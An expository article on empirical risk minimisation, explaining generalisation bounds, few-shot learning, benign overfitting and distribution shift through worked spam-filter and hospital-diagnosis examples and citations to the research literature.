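# Why machine-learned systems fail in new contexts, and when empirical risk minimisation is unreliable

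## Empirical risk minimisation and the assumption it rests on

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for instance, starts from a few thousand emails that people have already sorted, and training produces a rule for sorting new ones. Most such training picks the rule with the lowest average error on the examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It works well when new cases resemble the old ones. The rule can fail when people use it in a different setting, such as at a second hospital, in another country or with a newer camera, and researchers disagree about whether a learned system can notice such a change and adjust to it.

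In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, September 2020), Futoma, Simons and colleagues wrote that the learned systems of the time "typically cannot identify differences in contexts, let alone adapt to them". The sentence is part of a hypothetical story set during the COVID-19 pandemic. A colleague asks an intensive-care doctor whether the hospital's new model for predicting deaths can help decide who gets a ventilator. The doctor hesitates because the research behind the model may have used data from patients in China and Italy some months earlier, and practice has changed since.

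A context is the set of circumstances that generate the data, which technical papers also call an environment or a domain. Futoma and colleagues do not formally define the term, but their list of threats to a model shows its scope. The list includes treatment standards that change over time, admission criteria that differ between hospitals, patients' age and genetics, the sampling rate of a bedside monitor, and the country's resources.

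The only source they cite for the claim is a survey of a different problem. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reviews few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples that come with the right answer. In its analysis, the core issue is that the "empirical risk minimizer" becomes unreliable when examples are scarce, because the rule that scores best on a small sample may do much worse on further cases of the same kind. That analysis assumes that old and new cases all come from the same source. The survey discusses changed contexts separately, under domain adaptation, one of several neighbouring problems it distinguishes from its own. Its example is a system that learns to judge sentiment from comments on films and must then judge comments on everyday goods.

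The survey gives the 2020 claim some indirect support. Wang and colleagues write that the AI techniques of the time could not generalise rapidly from a few examples, as people can, and a model that had to adjust to a new hospital from its first dozen patients would face that difficulty. The cited analysis offers no evidence on whether a system can identify a difference in contexts, so the claim may still be true but needs other evidence. Having too little data and moving to a new context are also separate problems with different remedies. If a model has too few records from hospital A, collecting more will fix the shortage but may not help once the model moves to hospital B.

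### Risk and empirical risk

The vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory, which Soviet mathematicians began to develop in the 1960s. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) stated the ERM principle compactly, in a form that later papers repeat almost symbol for symbol. A source draws inputs x independently from a distribution that is "fixed but unknown". A supervisor assigns an answer y to each input, also according to a fixed and unknown distribution. The learning machine's task is to choose, from a given set of functions, the one that comes closest to the supervisor's answers.

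In the case of the spam filter, x is a message and y is the verdict of the person who sorted it. Suppose the filter can use only rules of the form "call it spam if it contains the word w", with w from a list of 1,000 words. Those 1,000 rules are the hypothesis class H, the set of candidates from which the algorithm can choose. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on the mistake that rule h makes on one message. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The risk of a rule is its average loss over the whole distribution P that produces the messages:

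R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Here E stands for the average over all pairs (x, y) from P. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h) is simply the probability that the rule gets the next message wrong. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows P. The empirical risk, by contrast, takes only arithmetic. It is the average loss over the n messages in the training set:

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

ERM uses the second quantity as a stand-in for the first. It counts the mistakes each of the 1,000 words' rules makes on the training messages and returns the rule with the fewest, which is called the empirical risk minimiser. The principle is very general. Vapnik pointed out that least squares and maximum likelihood, two standard methods in classical statistics, are both instances of it.

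### A guarantee for a finite set of rules

Suppose classifying by the best word gets 1,200 of 10,000 training messages wrong, an empirical risk of 0.12. The simplest theorem for drawing a conclusion about future mail from this figure is the bound for finite classes. Zhao (2026) proves it in a few lines in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

Take first a single rule that someone chose before looking at the data. Its verdicts on the n messages are like n tosses of a biased coin, each wrong with probability R(h), and Rₙ(h) is the proportion that came out wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that the proportion strays from the true probability by ε or more:

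Pr( |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

ERM does not choose in advance, however. It searches the whole class and returns the rule that looks best, and a rule can look best partly through luck with this particular sample. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. The chance that at least one of the |H| rules strays by ε or more is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the probability of failure that one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

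|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

For the spam filter, with |H| = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of 40,000 is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, whose square root is about 0.023. So with 95% confidence, the chosen word will misjudge between 9.7% and 14.3% of future messages, and no other word on the list will have an error rate more than 0.046 lower, since the estimates for the chosen word and the truly best word are each off by at most 0.023. The margin grows slowly with the length of the list, because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm. It would be 0.014 for a single rule fixed in advance and 0.030 for a list of a million words.

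The proof assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Because the examples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality can treat 10,000 messages as 10,000 trials; ten thousand copies of one message would carry only as much information as one. Because they are identically distributed, the expected loss on each trial is R(h). R(h) is the risk under P, the distribution behind the training set, so the bound applies to future mail only if future mail also comes from P. The proof does not establish this condition, and the formula gives a margin of 0.023 whether or not it holds.

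In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) objects to relying on ERM where errors can do serious harm. A central objection is that the training samples may come from a different distribution than the one met in use, and it may be impossible to find out which distribution they came from. Varshney adds that risk is a long-run average, whereas a model in use handles a finite number of cases. A doctor who uses even the best possible rule for a handful of patients may therefore see a much higher error rate than R(h).

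A neural network's adjustable numbers, its weights, can take a continuum of values, so the class of rules is infinite. Theorists have replaced the count of rules with measures of how many different labellings a class can produce, but for large networks the resulting worst-case bounds tend to be too loose to be useful. Zhao notes that many networks have far more weights than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet still do well on natural data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from firms such as Airbus, Thales and Renault, also concedes that most historical bounds do not explain why deep learning works in practice.

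Practitioners avoid this problem by using a test set that played no part in training. The finished network is then a single rule fixed before testing, so the one-rule version of the bound applies however large the network is. With 10,000 test images, the margin is 0.014 at 95% confidence. But this method still relies on the same assumption, that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process in use.

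### How closely modern training follows the principle

Training an image classifier is close to the textbook case of ERM. Vapnik reported on a five-layer network for reading digits from US mail, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. Trained to minimise the empirical risk, the network misread 5.1% of the test images, against about 2.5% for people. A special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises Rₙ(w) + γ‖w‖², where w is the weights and γ sets the penalty's strength. It is one kind of regularisation, which means accepting a worse fit to the training data in the hope of a lower risk. Regularisation departs from pure ERM, but its aim is still to lower the risk under P.

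Pretraining a language model can also be treated as ERM, with some adjustment. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) analyse this as ERM in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. Neighbouring words depend on one another, which violates the i.i.d. assumption, so they apply the assumption to whole documents instead. Each document is an independent draw with its own hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes some words more likely than others. New documents come from the same distribution as the training documents.

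On this picture, a change of context between documents does not violate the i.i.d. assumption, provided the training documents cover the same mix of contexts. The model can estimate the hidden context from the words so far, and one of the error terms in the bound of Kong and colleagues shrinks as the document gets longer. They prove this for an idealised kind of text that they do not present as a realistic model of language. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the 2020 claim, because it shows that a rule learned by ERM can adjust to context, at least within the range of contexts that P contains.

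Counting documents rather than tokens leaves far fewer samples on which to base a bound. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, observe that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They use an inequality for dependent sequences, which lets them count tokens. For a typical model, their bound allows the risk to exceed the empirical risk by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of logarithmic loss), when the empirical risk is around 2 and random guessing would score about 11. The bound is loose but still informative. It also covers only newly sampled next tokens for passages in the training data, which is a weaker guarantee than one covering new passages.

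When text is abundant, developers typically make a single pass over it, as Xu, Wu and colleagues explain in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Strictly speaking, this no longer minimises an average over a fixed training set. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) restates the classical result that, if each update uses a fresh example, training takes noisy steps down the risk itself. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) constructs a problem in which one pass can find a rule whose risk is low but whose empirical risk is well above the minimum. Single-pass training thus avoids some of the problems with finite samples, but it still depends on P, since the risk it reduces is the risk on the kind of text that the corpus contains.

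This exception may not last, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and training repeatedly on the same text brings overfitting back. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model with 257 million parameters trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens reached a loss of 3.88 on held-out text with the usual weight decay. Much stronger weight decay, tuned together with the other settings, lowered the loss to 3.42. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best weight decay for its most oversized models was 30 times standard practice.

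Pretraining also minimises only the risk of mispredicting text. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this loss can be a poor predictor of success on later tasks. On a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage of good but rare answers could get worse. Developers therefore train models further, and *Select and Improve* (2026) describes the two usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which is again ERM, raises the probability of the responses in a fixed set of prompt-response pairs. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own responses, with a reward of, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

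Reinforcement learning departs further from empirical risk minimisation, because the training data no longer come from a fixed distribution. *TMS* (2026) points out that the responses come from the model being trained and change as its abilities change. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) treats the process as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. The prompts still come from a set that the developers collected, so a version of the original assumption remains. High average reward on those prompts supports a conclusion about other prompts only if the others resemble them.

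### Three sources of unreliability

An empirical risk minimiser is unreliable when its low empirical risk does not mean low risk where people will use it. This can happen when there are too few examples. With 20 messages instead of 10,000, the margin for the 1,000 spam rules grows from 0.023 to 0.51, which is too wide to rule out much. Some word on the list may then, by luck, perfectly separate spam from non-spam in the 20 messages.

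More data of the same kind does not always break a tie between rules. If "prize" and "winner" always appear together in mail drawn from P, the rule based on "prize" and the rule based on "winner" have the same empirical risk at any sample size, and ERM gives no reason to prefer either. The choice is harmless until the filter receives messages from a school that announce a prize day without naming a winner.

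A rule can fail in a new context even when plenty of examples supported it and no other rule competed with it. The word "invoice" may be an excellent sign of spam in a private mailbox and a terrible one in an accounts department. The proof is valid for the private mailbox, but it doesn't apply to the accounts department, because the mail there comes from a distribution other than P.

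## Too few examples

The small-sample failure that Wang and colleagues describe is usually called overfitting, where the chosen rule fits accidents of the sample instead of the real pattern. In *A survey on few-shot class-incremental learning*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the problem the same way and add that noisy examples can do the same damage as having too few.

### Where the error comes from

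The analysis by Wang and colleagues compares three rules. The best rule of all, ĥ, has the lowest risk that any rule could reach. The best rule in the class, h*, has the lowest risk among the candidates in H. ERM returns hₙ, the empirical risk minimiser. The total error is the gap in risk between hₙ and ĥ, averaged over the random draw of the training set, and it splits into two parts:

E[ R(hₙ) − R(ĥ) ] = E[ R(h*) − R(ĥ) ] + E[ R(hₙ) − R(h*) ]

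The first term on the right is the approximation error, which comes from searching only within H. It does not depend on the training examples, so collecting more of them cannot reduce it. The second term is the estimation error, which comes from choosing by the sample instead of by the true risk. It grows when examples are few.

With few examples, a useless rule can have an empirical risk of zero by chance. Suppose a spam filter chooses among 1,000 rules, each based on a word that has nothing to do with spam, so that each rule is right about a message half the time, independently of the others. Each rule has a 1/1,024 chance of sorting all 10 messages in a sample correctly. The chance that none of the rules does so is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.38, so about 62% of the time at least one useless rule has an empirical risk of zero. With 20 messages, this happens only about 0.1% of the time.

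If we now add one good rule, which misjudges 10% of messages, and the best conceivable filter misjudges 4%, the approximation error is 0.06 regardless of the sample. If ERM breaks ties at random, it picks the good rule about 24% of the time with 10 messages, 74% with 20 and 99% with 40. Picking a wrong rule raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.50, so the estimation error is about 0.3 with 10 messages, 0.1 with 20 and less than 0.01 with 40.

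Shortening the list of words would also lower the estimation error, but doing so blindly may remove the good rule. Wang and colleagues make the same point about simple classes such as linear classifiers. A few examples are enough to choose a rule from such a class, but real problems are usually too complicated for any rule in it. Lowering the estimation error without losing the good rules takes prior knowledge, which is information about the task that does not come from the few examples.

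### Three ways to use prior knowledge

Wang and colleagues sort few-shot methods by whether they use prior knowledge to add data, shrink the class of possible rules, or improve the search through that class.

Augmentation is the simplest way to add data. A shifted, cropped or mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so one labelled image can yield several. Choosing the changes requires knowledge of the images, because a change that suits one kind may ruin another. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, left out mirroring because orientation can carry meaning in medical images, alphabets and musical notation. Text is harder to augment than images because a changed sentence must still obey syntax.

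*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) shrinks the class. A network f first learns, from other classes with plenty of examples, to turn each image into a point so that similar images lie close together. In a new task, the method averages the points of the few examples of each class k to get a prototype c_k, and gives class k a probability proportional to

exp( −d(f(x), c_k) )

where d is a distance. The few examples now have to settle only one average per class instead of all the network's weights. Wang and colleagues warn that such methods may not work well when the new task is not closely related to the ones behind f.

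To improve the search, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) looks for starting weights θ₀ from which very little training is enough. On each of many practice tasks it takes a step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

φ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀)

Here L is the loss on the task's few training examples and α is the step size. MAML then measures how well the new weights φ do on other examples from the same task, and adjusts θ₀ to improve the result across all the practice tasks. The class of rules stays as large as before, but a short search from θ₀ reaches only nearby rules. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods often assume that practice tasks and new tasks come from one fixed distribution, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to tasks instead of messages.

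### Pretrained models as the source of prior knowledge

Large pretrained models now do much of this work. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all leading language systems are now adaptations of one of a few such models. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, explicitly present pretraining as a remedy for the unreliable minimiser. Their example is a network that trains first on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, and then on a few hundred medical images. The second stage makes far fewer updates than the first, so the weights have little chance to move towards quirks of the small dataset. Pretraining therefore acts as regularisation. It can also do harm if the two sets of images are too different, which is called negative transfer.

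Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured how the choice of pretraining data affects few-shot accuracy. They trained three older few-shot designs, including prototypical networks, on eight image datasets and always tested them on classes absent from pretraining. Compared with training on the few examples alone, pretraining on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points, and pretraining on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. Standard benchmarks pretrain on the same dataset, so they tend to overstate how well few-shot methods will work in practice. Someone with ten scans of a rare disease, for example, is unlikely to have thousands of labelled scans of similar diseases to pretrain on.

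Results varied widely around the averages. In one test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, models had to choose among 20 characters after seeing five examples of each. The standard arrangement, pretraining on other Omniglot characters, gave 61.7% accuracy. Pretraining on a different dataset gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, depending on the dataset, so a well-chosen one could do better than the standard arrangement.

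Prior knowledge can also come from invented data. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe, makes predictions from small tables. As *TabClustPFN* (2026) explains, its pretraining used about 130 million synthetic tables, and it then handles a new table in a single pass with its weights fixed. The network learns to approximate

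p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the new table's labelled rows and φ is now a process that could have generated them. ERM stakes everything on one rule. This formula averages the predictions of all the candidate processes, weighted by how plausible each one is given the rows, so a process that fits ten rows by luck need not decide the answer alone.

The plausibility of a process also depends on how common it was among the synthetic tables. The method therefore works to the extent that the real table resembles the ones in pretraining, as *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on similar models, states.

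Many real tables seem to meet this condition. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of ordinary i.i.d. tables, where pretrained models have overtaken the decision-tree methods that were long the default. Carefully tuned conventional networks still score higher on very large tables and on tables whose test rows come from a later period or an unseen group, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks even on later periods and unseen groups. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* suggests that the advantage of pretrained models may disappear on patient data.

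### When every minimiser fails although learning is possible

ERM can also fail when the sample contains enough information for another method to succeed. The clearest results concern stochastic convex optimisation, a simplified setting in which theorists can prove what various training methods do.

A rule in this setting is a vector w of d numbers whose length is at most 1. The loss is convex in w, so it has no separate dips where a search could get stuck, and it cannot change faster than w does. The n training examples are i.i.d. The excess risk is the risk of the chosen w minus the lowest risk that any allowed w achieves, which is pure estimation error in Wang and colleagues' terms.

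Feldman's *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016) proved that some minimisers can fail here unless the number of examples grows in proportion to d. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) sets out the construction, which resembles the useless spam rules. It uses a large collection of nearly perpendicular directions in which w can point. Each example marks a random half of them, and the loss is 1 if w points in a marked direction and ½ otherwise. The probability that all n examples leave a given direction unmarked is 1/2ⁿ, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Once d is a modest multiple of n, at least one direction is therefore probably unmarked. If w points in that direction, its loss is ½ on every training example, but its risk is at least ¾.

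*The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) showed that, in d dimensions, about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every minimiser to have an excess risk of at most ε. This matches Feldman's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, a problem with a million dimensions and ε = 0.1 needs about 10 million examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates w on one example at a time, needs on the order of 1/ε², or 100, however large d is.

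Feldman's problem also has good minimisers, such as w = 0, which has low risk, so it does not show that a typical minimiser can do badly. Burla and Livni (2026) proved this in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For any n, they construct a convex problem of dimension d = 6n with a single exact minimiser. With probability at least ½, that minimiser has an excess risk above a constant that does not depend on n. So does every other w whose empirical risk is within about 1/n^(3/2) of the minimum. An earlier example with a unique bad minimiser needed a dimension exponential in n, and even a tiny departure from the exact minimum could avoid the high risk.

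The construction divides w into two parts. A linear term in the loss makes one part record which examples are in the sample. The other part is a direction in a version of Feldman's problem. A further convex term links the two, so that the empirical risk is lowest when the direction gives low loss on the recorded examples and high loss on all the others. Only 2n different examples exist, all equally likely, so a new case has at least a 50% chance of being one that isn't in the sample.

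The rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Method | Excess risk with n examples |
|---|---|
| Worst minimiser, on the worst convex problem | d/n + 1/√n |
| Every near-exact minimiser, on the problem of Burla and Livni | a constant, with probability at least ½ |
| ERM plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ about 1/√n | at most 1/√n, on every convex problem |
| SGD | at most 1/√n, on every convex problem |

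Regularised ERM succeeds because it can choose a solution whose empirical risk is above the minimum. If we ignore constants, then with 10,000 examples every solution within a millionth of the minimum fails on the constructed problem, while a suitable solution about a hundredth above it does well. For tolerances between those two, nobody yet knows whether there is a problem on which every solution within the tolerance fails.

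Gradient descent on a whole training set of n examples can generalise well or badly, depending largely on the number of steps T multiplied by the step size η. If ηT is around √n, suitable settings give an excess risk of about 1/√n on any convex problem. Once ηT reaches about n^(3/2), gradient descent nearly minimises the training loss, and on a specially constructed problem its excess risk does not shrink as n grows.

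This worst-case result shows that, for each sample size, there is a problem on which every near-exact minimiser fails. It does not establish how often such problems arise. Burla and Livni acknowledge this objection, but answer that SGD and regularised ERM succeed on every convex problem, so the success of these methods cannot depend on typical minimisers being good. The lower bounds for gradient descent do not cover smooth losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. For ERM in practice, the theorem is a reason not to treat a very low training loss by itself as evidence of generalisation.

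### Large networks that fit their training data perfectly

Neural networks often work well even when their designers go against this warning. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even after the experimenters had replaced every label with a random one. Their error on test images was then 90%, the same as guessing. Networks of the same kind predict well when trained on the true labels, so a network with zero training error may predict new images well or no better than chance.

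The classical expectation was that a growing model captures more of the real pattern up to a certain size, beyond which the extra flexibility goes into fitting noise. The size at which a model can fit every training example is called the interpolation threshold. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), overfitting past this threshold may be benign, with accurate predictions almost everywhere, or catastrophic, with wrong predictions everywhere except at the training points. In many experiments, the test error peaks near the threshold and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

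Mathematicians have proved that benign overfitting occurs in linear regression under explicit conditions on the data, provided the method chooses the perfect fit with the smallest weights. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this fit must match the noise in every training label, but can do so mostly in directions that barely affect the average prediction over the training distribution. The same noise could start to matter in a context where inputs varied more along those directions.

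Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers a more general explanation: a flexible model does well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows steeply for the higher powers. Given points on a line, it fits a line. Given pure noise, it can still pass through every point. The matching guarantee assigns each rule a weight π(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

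R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Equal weights give the one-sided finite-class bound. Unequal weights allow an infinite class, because only the chosen rule's weight enters the formula. One option is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the rule's compressed description. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the margin is then about 0.24 for a rule that compresses to 1,000 bytes and about 0.07 for one that compresses to 100 bytes. Wilson cites a tighter bound of this family for a network with millions of weights, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with 95% confidence. This is far above the network's actual error but much tighter than the older worst-case bounds.

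A further question is why simple rules should be the right ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this preference for simplicity differs from the classical trade-off, because it picks the simplest of many perfect fits and so sacrifices no fit to the training data. The paper also asks what makes such a preference "reasonable". Wilson answers partly with the empirical claim that real data tend to be compressible and that trained networks tend towards compressible rules. If that is correct, the good behaviour of large networks depends on a match between the model and the kind of data it is used on, and no theorem about minimisers in general could guarantee that behaviour.

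The contrast with Burla and Livni is sharpest for guess and check, which draws random weights until it finds a set that fits the data. Wilson reports experiments in which networks found this way predicted about as well as networks trained by SGD. On Burla and Livni's convex problem, the same method must fail if it requires a near-exact fit. The findings are compatible because the experiments concern particular networks on natural images, while the theorem concerns a problem designed so that fitting the data closely leads to poor predictions.

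Overfitting is not always benign in large language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, models were trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text, and under the usual weight decay, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Stronger weight decay restored the benefit of size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that stronger weight decay cuts the coefficient measuring overfitting from repetition by about 70%. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller changes also help, such as cutting the text into sequences differently on each pass.

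Averaging several separately trained models helped further. The extrapolated loss levels off at 3.43 as a single model grows larger, and at 3.34 as more 300-million-parameter models are averaged together. One proposed explanation is that each model happens to learn different features of the same data, and the average can use all of them.

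## What a change of context does to the guarantee

The finite-class bound covers new cases from P, the distribution behind the training examples. Suppose people then use the rule in a context with another distribution, Q. Researchers call any difference between P and Q a distribution shift. Let R_P(h) be the risk in the training context, until now simply R(h), and let R_Q(h) be the risk in the new one. Then

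R_Q(h) = Rₙ(h) + [ R_P(h) − Rₙ(h) ] + [ R_Q(h) − R_P(h) ]

The empirical risk Rₙ(h) is known. The first bracket is the sampling term, which shrinks as the sample grows and is limited by the finite-class bound. The second bracket is the shift term, which compares two whole distributions, so the number of training examples does not appear in it.

The spam filter from earlier misclassified 12% of its 10,000 training messages, and the margin for the sampling term was 0.023. Training on a million messages would cut that margin to 0.0023. But if the same rule misclassifies 30% of the mail in an accounts department, the shift term is about 0.18 no matter how many private messages were used in training. The shift term can also be negative, since a mailbox that receives only crude spam may be easier to filter than the original one.

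In a lecture on transferring rules between contexts, Ye Tian (2024) gives a bound with the same structure. One term falls in proportion to 1/√n. Two others measure how far the correct answers and the inputs have changed, and they do not depend on n.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y can be factored in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

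Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of answers for a given input, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a diagnostic rule misjudges 4% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones. If 90% of the training hospital's patients are under 60, the rule's risk there is 5.6%. At a hospital where only 30% are under 60, its risk is 15.2%, even though a patient of a given age with given symptoms is equally likely to be ill at either hospital.

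Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a rule detects 90% of flu cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without flu. If half of the training patients have flu, 95% of its positive results are correct. Outside flu season, when 2% of patients have flu, only 27% of its positive results are correct. The overall error falls from 7.5% to 5.1%, but a rule that never predicted flu would now be wrong only 2% of the time.

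Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, after a better treatment is introduced, patients with the same readings die less often, and a model trained on older records overestimates their risk of death.

These shifts can occur together, and their definitions overlap because a change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y | X) too. Zhao cautions that naming a shift helps diagnose the problem but guarantees nothing. For example, a method designed for covariate shift helps only if P(Y | X) is stable. Checking this requires known values of Y from the new context, since records without diagnoses show only how P(X) has changed.

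### A case with two features

Suppose a model must diagnose a disease from two yes-or-no features. Feature A agrees with the diagnosis for 85% of patients in every hospital. Feature B agrees for 95% of patients in the training hospital but only 40% in a second hospital. Feature B might be a mark that staff at the training hospital put on the scans of patients they already suspected were ill, and that staff elsewhere use for another purpose.

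| Rule | Risk in the training hospital | Risk in the next hospital | Shift term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Follow B | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

ERM picks B because B has the lower error in training. In the new context, B's error rises from 5% to 60%, which is worse than tossing a coin. B is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training context but not in others. Training can also favour shortcuts for reasons other than their low training error.

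Letting the rule combine both features doesn't help. If half the patients are ill and A and B make their mistakes independently, then B is right 77% of the time when the two disagree in the training hospital, so the best combined rule still follows B.

More data from the first hospital makes ERM less likely to pick A, which has the lower error at the next hospital. With 10 patients, and ties broken at random, ERM has about a 24% chance of picking A. With 100 patients the chance is below 1%. The average error at the next hospital therefore rises from about 49% to almost 60% as the training set grows. If records from the next hospital made up more than about 18% of a large training set, A would have the lower average error on that set and ERM would pick it.

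Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that ERM on one context converges to the best rule for that context, and that this rule may do badly in others. He also argues that a rule based only on causal features has the same risk everywhere. This doesn't follow from his proof, because some patients may be harder to diagnose than others even with the right features, and the rule's risk would then be higher at a hospital with more of them.

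### A bound that includes the shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound on the risk in a new context. For yes-or-no classification, every rule h in the class H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The source risk, R_P(h), is the risk in the training context, which ordinary testing can estimate.

The divergence, d(P, Q), measures how differently the rules in H behave in the two contexts. For any two rules, take the difference between how often they disagree in one context and how often they disagree in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference:

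d(P, Q) = 2 max | P( h(x) ≠ h′(x) ) − Q( h(x) ≠ h′(x) ) |

This formula does not use labels, so unlabelled records from both contexts are enough to estimate it. A simpler version of the divergence comes from training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and it increases with the classifier's accuracy.

The joint error, λ, is the lowest total of the two risks that any single rule in H achieves:

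λ = min [ R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ]

If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both contexts, so training only in the old context is unlikely to produce a good rule for the new one.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. In the new context, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often than in the old context, where they can disagree only if at least one is wrong, which happens at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

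For the two hospitals, let H contain only "follow A" and "follow B", and assume again that their mistakes are independent. The rules disagree on 18.5% of patients in the first hospital and 57% in the second, so ½ d is the difference, 0.385. The joint error λ is 0.30, which A achieves. The bound for B is 0.05 + 0.385 + 0.30 = 0.735, and B's true risk in the second hospital is 0.60. The bound for A is 0.835, although its true risk there is 0.15. Since d and λ are the same for every rule in the class, the bound ranks rules by their source risk, so here it ranks B first, as ERM does.

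Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted mixture of many labelled cases from the old context and a few from the new one. The best weight depends on the divergence, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the class. In their sentiment classification test, an intermediate weight did better than using either context alone or weighting every example equally.

The bound describes real networks only loosely. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers by ERM and tested them in unseen contexts, such as handwritten digits at a new angle. The bound was loose because the divergence was large. The joint error was generally small, so a single rule using the networks' learned features could have worked in both contexts. Old and new images can be easy to tell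 apart without being hard to classify. For example, a network may recognise both a digit rotated by 15 degrees and one rotated by 45.

Vedantam and colleagues also checked whether the bound could predict which networks would do well in the new context. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated, the best version of the bound scored 0.509. That version included λ, which nobody can compute without labels from the new context. Without λ, the score fell to 0.152. The error on held-out images from the training contexts scored 0.712 by itself, so adding the divergence to it made the prediction worse.

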